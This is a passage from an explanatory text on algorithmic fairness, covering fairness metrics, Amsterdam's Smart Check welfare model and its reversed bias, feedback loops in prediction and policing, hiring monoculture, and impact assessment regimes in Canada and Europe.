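These gaps arise because room A has clearer cases, with scores further from 0.5. The impossibility results don't explain them, since the base rates are equal. The example rules out every criterion except calibration within groups. Hedden thinks this one may be a requirement of fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups.

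The example shows that a gap in error rates alone does not prove that a predictor is unfair. Hedden accepts that a gap can still be evidence of unfairness, and that real groups differ from rooms. Nobody assigns race or nationality at random, and both affect the features a model uses. A deployer who finds a gap therefore has to look for its cause. One group may have more borderline cases, but the label may also be skewed or a feature missing.

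Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different measures, in a reply that Hertweck summarises in *People are not coins* (2023). Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, go further than Hedden and argue that unequal calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, agrees with Hedden that equal false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group, which may mean using different thresholds for different groups if a wrongful decision hurts one group more.

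Calibration also protects applicants less than it seems to. The invented city could score every applicant at their district's base rate and ignore everything else in their file. The scores would be perfectly calibrated between districts, but a careful applicant in a district with many errors could do nothing to get a lower score. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Hu adds that scores calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for every other grouping unless the scores are perfectly accurate. Hedden himself says calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

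Some researchers have looked for a measure that avoids the conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but, unlike it, is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Another philosopher, Eva, proposes that differences between groups' average scores should match the differences between their base rates. But each new measure still needs a moral argument for using it.

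The most useful guide to choosing a measure is probably what happens to people after a prediction. Chouldechova illustrates this with a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the added penalty. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate serve an average of 2.4 months more than those in the other group. If the same rating led to job training instead, the gap would favour the group with the higher rate.

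A city that worries about flagging blameless applicants should look at false positive rates. If it worries that investigators will trust flags too much, it should look at false discovery rates. If it is handing out help, it should look at the people the model misses. Amsterdam had to make such a choice.

### Amsterdam's choice

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of welfare applications. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

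The 15 features included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than 50% of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model was therefore trained on a group very different from the applicants it would score, and the labels could have included any bias in the caseworkers' past judgements.

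The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. Its Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the system as disproportionate, pointing out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other features in response, but they continued after the council asked them to stop in March 2022.

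The city chose the false positive share as its measure of fairness so that no group would bear more than its share of wrongful investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure reflected the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the harm to vulnerable groups.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship, against men, and most of all against people with a non-Western nationality, whom it was nearly twice as likely to flag wrongly as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

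| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model's false positive rate was much higher for non-Dutch applicants, but its false discovery rate was somewhat higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The four-fifths rule does not apply to Dutch welfare, but if avoiding a flag counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio is 46.96/65.42, or 0.72, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

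These figures also determine the base rates. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p, so 1 − p is 13.70/25.86 for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88 for non-Dutch applicants. This makes the base rates about 47% and 60%. The model caught about 44% of the Dutch cases that needed investigation and 59% of the non-Dutch ones. Putting everything into the identity gives:

| | p/(1 − p) | FDR/(1 − FDR) | TPR | FPR |
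|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.259 |
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 |

The last column matches the published rates, as it must, because the base rates and TPRs come from the same figures. The match confirms that the numbers are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right. The base rates also depend on the judgement of the people who decided which applications needed investigating.

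Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70% and the base rates had stayed the same. The city would have met its target, but the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 13.70/40.3, or about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged, because a group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer such people among whom the same share of wrongful flags is divided.

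### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose a training set has 1,000 files, 400 from people with a non-Western nationality and 600 from people with a Western one. The label "investigation worthy" is on 240 of the non-Western files and 270 of the Western files, for an overall rate of 51%. Each labeled non-Western file gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.51/0.24, or 0.85, and each labeled Western file gets 1.13. Files without the label get 1.23 if they are non-Western and 0.89 if they are Western. After weighting, both groups have a rate of 51%, so the model is less likely to learn to associate a non-Western nationality, or features that go with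 it, with investigation. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions.

By the city's measure, this worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry in the Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

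However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness to people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women.

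The theorems show only that the measures cannot all be equal when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one gap is mathematically guaranteed to widen another. A better model can narrow several gaps at once. With the same base rates of 47% and 60%, a model that caught 90% of true cases in both groups and had false positive rates of 5% and 8% would have false discovery rates of 5.9% and 5.6%. Both gaps would be much smaller than Amsterdam's.

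Even without a better model, the city had some choice about what would get worse. The identity shows that, with the base rate fixed, lowering the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants means either lowering their false discovery rate or catching fewer of their true cases. Their false discovery rate was already lower than that of Dutch applicants, so lowering it further widened the gap between the groups. The city could in principle have accepted more missed cases among non-Dutch applicants instead.

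Ionescu and colleagues found in simulations that reweighting moves errors between groups while changing overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will not see the shift. When the group with the higher base rate was a minority, the model missed 36.8% of that group's true cases after reweighting, up from 30.7%. When the group with the lower base rate was a minority, the model flagged 6.4% of that group, up from 4.7%. Missed cases are the greater worry in medicine, because patients go without care, while extra flags matter more in welfare investigations, because more people are investigated.

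### The pilot and the reversal

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to August according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation if an employee decided the application was worth investigating.

The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also sent more people for investigation than before and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation.

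The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. But the Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel.

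Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the model's training cases needed investigation, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants, which is a good explanation for the excess of flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this. But a threshold that is too low does not explain why the errors shifted from one group to another.

Reweighting may have contributed, since it raises the scores of people who resemble the group with the lower base rate. It cannot fully explain the reversal, because the same reweighted model had looked balanced on the earlier applications. The city also reweighted only by nationality, yet the gap between men and women reversed too. The models in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations used group membership as a feature, and Amsterdam's did not, so reweighting may have had a different effect in Amsterdam.

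The applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023, or the staff who judged the flagged applications may have applied different standards once the cases were real. Caseworkers under the old process had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The pilot's results fit that pattern, but this might be a coincidence.

Chance may also explain at least part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, z would be 1.4, the same as for the employer who selected 50 men and 40 women. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, z would be 2.1, just past the usual standard. With so few applications, a 22% difference may indicate a lasting bias but doesn't prove one.

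Some of the team wanted another year to find out. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable because the model had not shown a clear benefit and its mistakes could lead to home visits and delayed payments. But stopping did not make the process fair, since Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

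## Finding harms that arise from how a system is used

False positive rates, impact ratios and calibration all describe a model's outputs, but a flag affects an applicant only through what people do with it. An investigator has to open the file, decide whether to visit, and decide whether to hold back the payment in the meantime. The applicant may then find a lawyer or give up. The sociotechnical view counts all of this as part of the system. Much of the harm comes from how an institution uses the model, so someone who inspects only the model will miss it.

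### What designers leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to abstraction, a habit that computer scientists learn in their first course. Abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs and outputs, so that a programmer can use it without knowing what is inside or around it. This works well for software, but they argue that fairness is a property of a social system, such as a court or a job market, and that a tool used within one cannot be fair on its own. The five traps that Tsamados and colleagues took from this paper are ways of forgetting that a tool's fairness depends on the system around it.

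The framing trap is the mistake of examining too little of the system. Suppose a developer guarantees that a pre-trial risk tool recommends jail for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but overrule a third of the jail recommendations for the other, 30 defendants per 100 go to jail in the first group and 20 in the second. The guarantee still holds for the recommendations, so the disparity appears only in the jail records.

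A tool can also fail because someone moves it to a new setting, a problem called the portability trap. French engineers once designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Software is even easier to move. A method for screening job applications will run on court records without an error message, but its mistakes can do more harm in court, where a wrongly flagged defendant may lose their freedom, than in hiring, where a wrongly accepted applicant wastes an interview.

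Designers fall into the formalism trap when they assume a formula can fully capture fairness. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for poor work usually does not, even though the outcome data are identical. The categories in a formula can also be ambiguous. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text on these traps, points out that "race" can mean how people identify themselves, how others see them, what they look like, or how they think others see them. An employer who compares groups by self-reported race could miss discrimination by managers who judge race by appearance.

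The ripple effect trap is to assume that people will behave as they did before a new tool was introduced. When two otherwise similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the images. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead judges to think more about imprisoning dangerous people and less about rehabilitation, which has no score.

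Finally, the solutionism trap is overlooking the option of building nothing. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, without using a risk score.

Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, which is sensible because a county that decides it doesn't need a tool can skip the other four checks. They illustrate their argument with cases but don't measure how often each trap leads to harm.

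### A list of harms to search for

A designer who avoids the traps still needs to know what kinds of harm to look for. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five kinds with 20 sub-types. The last column of the table below applies their list to the invented city.

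| Kind of harm | Sub-types | What the city might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed | Forms with no option that fits some applicants' families |
| Allocative: unfair distribution of resources | Lost opportunities; lost money | Rent that people cannot pay while an investigation delays their benefit |
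| Quality of service: a system that works worse for some groups | Alienation; extra effort; loss of the service's benefits | Applicants whose foreign documents the scanner cannot read |
| Interpersonal: damage to relations between people, or to a person's sense of control | Loss of control; violence aided by technology; worse health; privacy violations | Neighbours who learn from an investigator that someone claims benefits |
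| Societal: damage to institutions and shared life | Harm to information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | People in need who stop applying |

The city would go through the list for each group of people the system affects, including those who never applied. For each possible harm, it would write down who would suffer it, how it would happen and what evidence would reveal it. Because testing the model could never reveal the problem with the neighbours, the city could look for it in its complaints or ask a sample of applicants after their visits.

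Some harms arise even when a product works as intended, so an accuracy test would not detect them. In one example from the review, a woman who had left a controlling boyfriend found that he kept appearing wherever she was. After her car's air conditioning turned itself off, she called customer support and learned that a second person was connected to the car's app.

Shelby and colleagues warn that any list of harms can limit which harms its users imagine. They gathered their sources in 2022, mostly from academic work, so they missed much of what community groups had learned. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025), a later review, shows that the warning was justified. It applied the list to 76 publications on disability and found 175 instances of harm, grouped into 48 patterns. Every sub-type appeared except environmental harm, and quality-of-service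 problems were the most common.

One wheelchair user's face login recognised the user's cat, but usually recognised the user only after they moved from the chair to the floor. Exam-monitoring software can treat uncontrolled eye movements as a sign of cheating. Deaf people had more trouble with missing punctuation in captions than with misspelt words, so a developer who only reduces the share of wrong words may leave the worse problem in place.

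The review also found three patterns that were missing from the original list. A blind person who relies on an app to describe a photograph may have to trust the description because they cannot check it. Organisations may adopt assistive technology too early because it is cheap, for example by replacing sign language interpreters with poor automatic translation that satisfies a legal duty on paper. And many systems treat disability as a medical defect in a person, which makes it harder to see how a lack of support contributes to it.

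A city using only the original list would have had no reason to look for any of these harms. The counts are a weaker result because they measure what researchers have written about, not how often each harm happens. One researcher labelled the instances, and 72 of the 76 publications came from venues run by a single computing society.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Some harms build up over time because a model's decisions affect the data used to train the next version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

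Perdomo and colleagues drop the usual assumption that predictions leave outcomes alone. They write D(θ) for the population that results from using a model with settings θ. A model's real error, which they call its performative risk, is then:

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on people drawn from D(θ)

Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the people they are about. Companies usually deal with this by using a model for a while and then retraining it on the new data.

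Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same equations can describe a bank. Suppose it has riskier and safer borrowers, and that with the same interest rate for everyone, 70% of the riskier ones and 30% of the safer ones would default. (These rates are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for riskier borrowers and 0.5 − θ for safer ones. Because the bank sets its rates by the prediction, the true default rate among riskier borrowers is:

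0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × θ

The first model, trained on the old data, predicts that 70% of riskier borrowers will default, so θ is 0.2. Once the bank charges them more, 74% default. The second model predicts 74%, but 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the true rate both settle at 75%, while the rate for safer borrowers falls to 25%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. It would score perfectly on a calibration test. But the bank's own pricing has widened the gap between the two kinds of borrower from 40 percentage points to 50.

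The model with the smallest real error predicts that 83% of riskier borrowers will default, and about 77% do. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because outcomes are easier to predict when most people in a group have the same one. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to make its customers' outcomes more predictable, which for riskier borrowers means more defaults.

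Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the population responds weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey, reports similar results for several companies that retrain at once, and for generative models trained partly on their own output if the share of generated data is small enough.

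### A policing loop

Feedback is a well-known worry about predictive policing. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of crime. It has 100 officers, who each record two offences a year wherever they work. Out of habit, the city starts with 60 officers in North and 40 in South. The table shows the number of officers in North under three policies.

| Year | Officers follow the shares of offences officers recorded | Ten officers move each year to the district with more recorded offences | Officers follow officers' records plus residents' reports |
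|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 51.25 |

Under the first policy, officers record 120 offences in North and 80 in South. Each year, the model correctly predicts that 60% of the next year's recorded offences will be in North, although North has no more crime than South. Under the second policy, the original imbalance grows until South has no officers. Under the third, residents also report 100 offences a year in each district, whatever the police do, and the imbalance halves every year.

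Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, explains why the third policy works. In the simplest version of his rule, each new prediction is:

next prediction = s + β × current prediction

Here s is the stable signal, the part of the data that the model does not affect, and β is the strength of the feedback. For North's share of the officers, s is 0.25 and β is 0.5, so the share moves towards 0.25/(1 − 0.5), or 50%. Under the first policy, s is zero and β is 1, so nothing corrects the starting error. Hardt proves that a developer can make retraining settle by penalizing large predictions, even when feedback is very strong. The result then follows the pattern of the stable signal, but at a different scale.

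But a stable signal can still be wrong. Suppose people in South trust the police less and report only 60 offences a year, while those in North still report 100. Even if the city starts with 50 officers in each district, the third policy will gradually move officers until North has 62.5, because North makes 62.5% of the reports. Uneven feedback can also produce different predictions for two groups with the same stable signal. If that signal is 0.1, but β is 0.2 for one group and 0.6 for the other, their predictions will settle at 0.125 and 0.25.

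Hardt also gives deployers a way to measure the feedback. In the third policy, North's number of officers falls by 5 and then by 2.5, and dividing the second change by the first gives a β of 0.5. This works only if nothing else is changing. Real policing is also more complicated than the example. Perdomo and colleagues note that extra officers may deter crime, which would weaken or reverse the loop.

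### Fair decisions that leave people worse off

Feedback can also undermine a fairness measure. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness criteria can harm the group they are meant to protect, even after a single round of decisions. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) explains their model using lending. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so the change in the group's average score shows whether the loans helped the group.

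Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that a disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. A bank that lends only to the safest 20 raises the group's average score by 7 points. If it also lends to the next 20, the average rises by 8 points instead. But if the bank has to match another group's approval rate of 80%, it must also lend to 40 of the people with a 50% chance. The group's average score then falls to 2 points below where it started, so the fairness rule leaves the group worse off than it would be if the bank only pursued profit.

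The result depends on the bank's estimates being right. If those 40 people really have a 70% chance of repaying, the same policy raises the average by 10 points. Liu and colleagues found that a natural form of measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness criteria help.

One recommendation is for lenders to aim directly at improving a group's finances. This requires knowing how a loan affects a borrower's finances, but banks rarely have this information. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that learns these effects from the outcomes of earlier decisions, such as borrowers' savings two years later. However, the bank has to make those decisions and wait for the outcomes before it can learn from them.

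### One vendor for many employers

A deployer can track all of its own applicants and still miss a harm that spans several organisations. When many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

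Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as attention to risk and speed of thought. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. The researchers treat the rest as rejected because employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to look at them.

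Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But pooling can hide large disparities. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A vendor recommends 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, and 60 Black and 30 white applicants for the second. The pooled rates are equal, but each job has an impact ratio of 0.5.

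The researchers therefore checked each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a position violated the four-fifths rule and the disparity was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact against them, after a correction meant to keep chance findings to no more than 5% of the positions identified. Without the correction, the figure would be 136 (17.6%). The corrected figure was 5.32% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

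The affected positions were popular and received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. The company had tried to remove bias from each model, and the games contained no overt information about race.

The researchers also looked at people who applied for several jobs. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were not recommended for any of them. The evidence is stronger for the larger group of 35,712 people who applied to four positions, of whom 10% were rejected every time. If each application had independently had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected every time. The researchers also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce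 when they used a more careful baseline with each position's own rejection rate.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. Different employers also shared 42 of the models. Applying more widely helps, but less than it would if the decisions were independent. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied to jobs linked to their earlier choices, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

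The finding of racial disparities is firmer than the finding of repeated rejection. The study cannot rule out that some applicants were rejected repeatedly because they were weak. Such applicants would probably fail with ten separate employers too, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. But the earlier researchers had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make employers agree about real applicants.

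The study is also limited because it covers one vendor with an unusual method, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers do not know how employers used the recommendations or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so they cannot say that anyone broke the law. Still, an employer that checked only its own hiring could not have discovered that the same people were being turned away elsewhere. Finding that pattern requires records from many employers, and in this case only the vendor had them.

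### Whether this can become a standard

A regulator could find an instruction to consider the institution too vague to enforce, because it has no pass-or-fail test like the four-fifths rule for employers. Selbst and colleagues accept that no designer can account for everything around a system. They suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical one, such as the judge as well as the risk score, and stating where the boundary lies. For the court, this means comparing how often each group goes to jail instead of how often the tool recommends jail, and both rates can be measured equally precisely.

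In the hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, whereas the guidance for New York City's hiring law appears to pool data across employers. Some positions have too few applicants to test individually. The researchers could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, so a regulator would need pooled figures as well.

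Other harms are harder to classify. The disability review lists the inability to check a system's output as a quality-of-service harm in one place and an interpersonal harm in another. Two auditors could easily disagree in the same way. Their disagreement would matter little if they were using the categories to search for problems, but it would matter a great deal if a fine depended on the category. For harms like these, a regulator can more reasonably require a deployer to show whom it asked, what it found and what it changed.

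## Assessing impacts in advance

An impact assessment is a documented attempt to predict how a system will affect people and decide how to respond, usually before anyone uses the system. It gives a deployer a standard way to show whom it consulted, what it found and what it changed. Governments already required similar studies for dams and motorways when researchers proposed impact assessments for algorithms. An organisation can change its plans most easily at this stage, but it knows least about the consequences.

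### The steps of an assessment

Suppose the invented city expects 5,000 benefit applications a year and wants to assess its model before using it. The first step is screening, or deciding whether the system needs an assessment at all. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a draft law that governments can copy, list which algorithmic decision-making systems (ADMSs) always need an assessment and which do not need one. These lists make it harder for a deployer to declare its own system harmless.

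The city then describes the system and its setting. The description covers the model's features, label and threshold, as well as what investigators do with a flag, how long an investigation takes and whether the applicant gets any money in the meantime. The city can use this description to work out who is affected. Besides applicants, this may include their children, landlords and neighbours, and people who decide not to apply. The city lists possible harms for each group, perhaps using the categories of Shelby and colleagues as a prompt.

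Next, the city rates how likely and how severe each harm is. Its tests showed that the model wrongly flags 9% of all applicants, which would be 450 people a year. If a fifth of them miss a rent payment because the investigation delays their money, 90 people a year are affected. But the fifth is a guess, and if the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the number could be anywhere from about 22 to 180. The city therefore knows to investigate that share before it goes any further.

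Many organisations use a simpler method, scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. An almost certain annoyance (5 × 1) and a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5) then both get a rating of 5. Readers can't tell from the rating which kind of harm it describes, or whether the assessor had any data.

The city also has to choose mitigations. Raising the threshold would reduce wrongful flags but miss more cases that need investigating. Paying benefits during an investigation would protect all 90 people without changing the model. Describing the setting first helps assessors see options like this. Some forms are designed to make assessors think beyond their first idea. An equality assessment published with *Updated guidance on automated decision making including profiling* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, required at least two mitigations for each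 negative impact before anyone could sign it off. Assessors can meet that requirement with mitigations that don't work. It also gives a busy official a reason to find no impact, since that answer needs only an explanation.

Finally, someone with enough authority approves the plan or sends it back. The city publishes the assessment and repeats it when the model, the rules or the applicants change. The European Law Institute's rules also provide for a supervisory authority, an audit by outside experts and a way for people to complain.

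### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government has turned these steps into a questionnaire that produces a score. Departments must complete it at the start of a project and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I, "little to no impact". The limits for Levels II and III are 50% and 75%, and anything higher is Level IV.

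The level determines which safeguards the department needs. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I system needs no review by outside experts and no special approval. At Level II and above, an expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. At Level III and above, a human must make the final decision and the department's most senior official must approve the system. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

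Two scoring rules can make a system look safer than it is. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, would be at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 48%, which puts it at Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction could be justified if the mitigations work, but departments earn many of the points for having a process, such as a documented way to test data for bias, regardless of what the tests find.

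Under the other rule, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has not looked into a risk can therefore get a lower score than one that looked and found a problem. Requiring the highest score instead would be more cautious and would give departments a reason to find out.

A real assessment shows how the scoring works. Employment insurance supports Canadians who have lost their jobs, and officials recalculate a claim when new information arrives. About 300,000 such cases arise each year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada described a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the "no change" cases so that officers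 could focus on the rest.

The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so the maximums below are only a rough guide to its scores.

| Area | Maximum in the current version | Points for the insurance model |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 2 |
| System | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 0 |
| Decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 9 |
| Data | 55 | 18 |
| Total | 169 | 30 |

The system was rated Level I. Most of its 30 points came from facts about data, such as drawing on several sources (4 points) and connecting to other computer systems (4 points). The questions about effects on people's rights, equality, health and finances, and on the environment, contributed only five points, because the department chose "little to no impact" each time.

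It had to explain each of those choices. For both rights and equality, it pasted in the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload that it had used to describe the project's benefits. For both health and the environment, it pasted in another paragraph about officers' time. It mentioned a possible harm only in its answer about finances, where it said the model could mark a claim as "no change" when the person was owed more money.

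The department did not estimate how many people this would affect. It gave the model's accuracy at spotting "no change" claims as 90%, which can mean two things. If 90% of the claims marked "no change" really need none, then 10,000 of every 100,000 marked claims were marked wrongly, and some of those claimants are owed money. But if the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, the figure can't be used to work out how many others it closes by mistake.

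Other answers are hard to reconcile. The department reported that the system would connect to other computer systems, which added risk points, but also that it would use the data in a closed system with no such connections, which earned a mitigation point. It said the process would not be difficult to explain, but that the system could not give reasons for its decisions. The department had consulted five groups inside the government and nobody outside it. An outside reviewer would probably have questioned these answers, but Level I systems do not require a reviewer.

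None of this proves that the model harmed anyone. Closing cases that would change nothing may well help people who are waiting for money. The department also planned random manual checks and promised that officers would recalculate a claim if the person asked. But Level I does not require the department to tell claimants that it uses the system, so someone whose case was wrongly closed may not know to ask.

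### The European methods

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment without any score. It applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services when they use most kinds of high-risk system, and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, the deployer has to describe:

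- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies a regulator of the results, using a template from the EU's AI Office. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the developer, and has to update anything that changes. Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system.

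The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own voluntary method, HUDERIA, in 2024. It has four parts: analysing the context, engaging with the people affected, rating risks and impacts, and planning mitigation. Assessors rate each harm by its scale (how badly it affects a person), scope (how many people it affects), reversibility and probability. For the city's delayed payments, the scale is large if a missed rent payment leads to eviction, the scope is about 90 people a year, and back pay reverses the loss of money but not the loss of a home.

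| | Canada's questionnaire | Article 27 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Federal departments | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Anyone who chooses to |
| How it rates harm | Points, which add up to one of four levels | A description, with no score | Four separate ratings |
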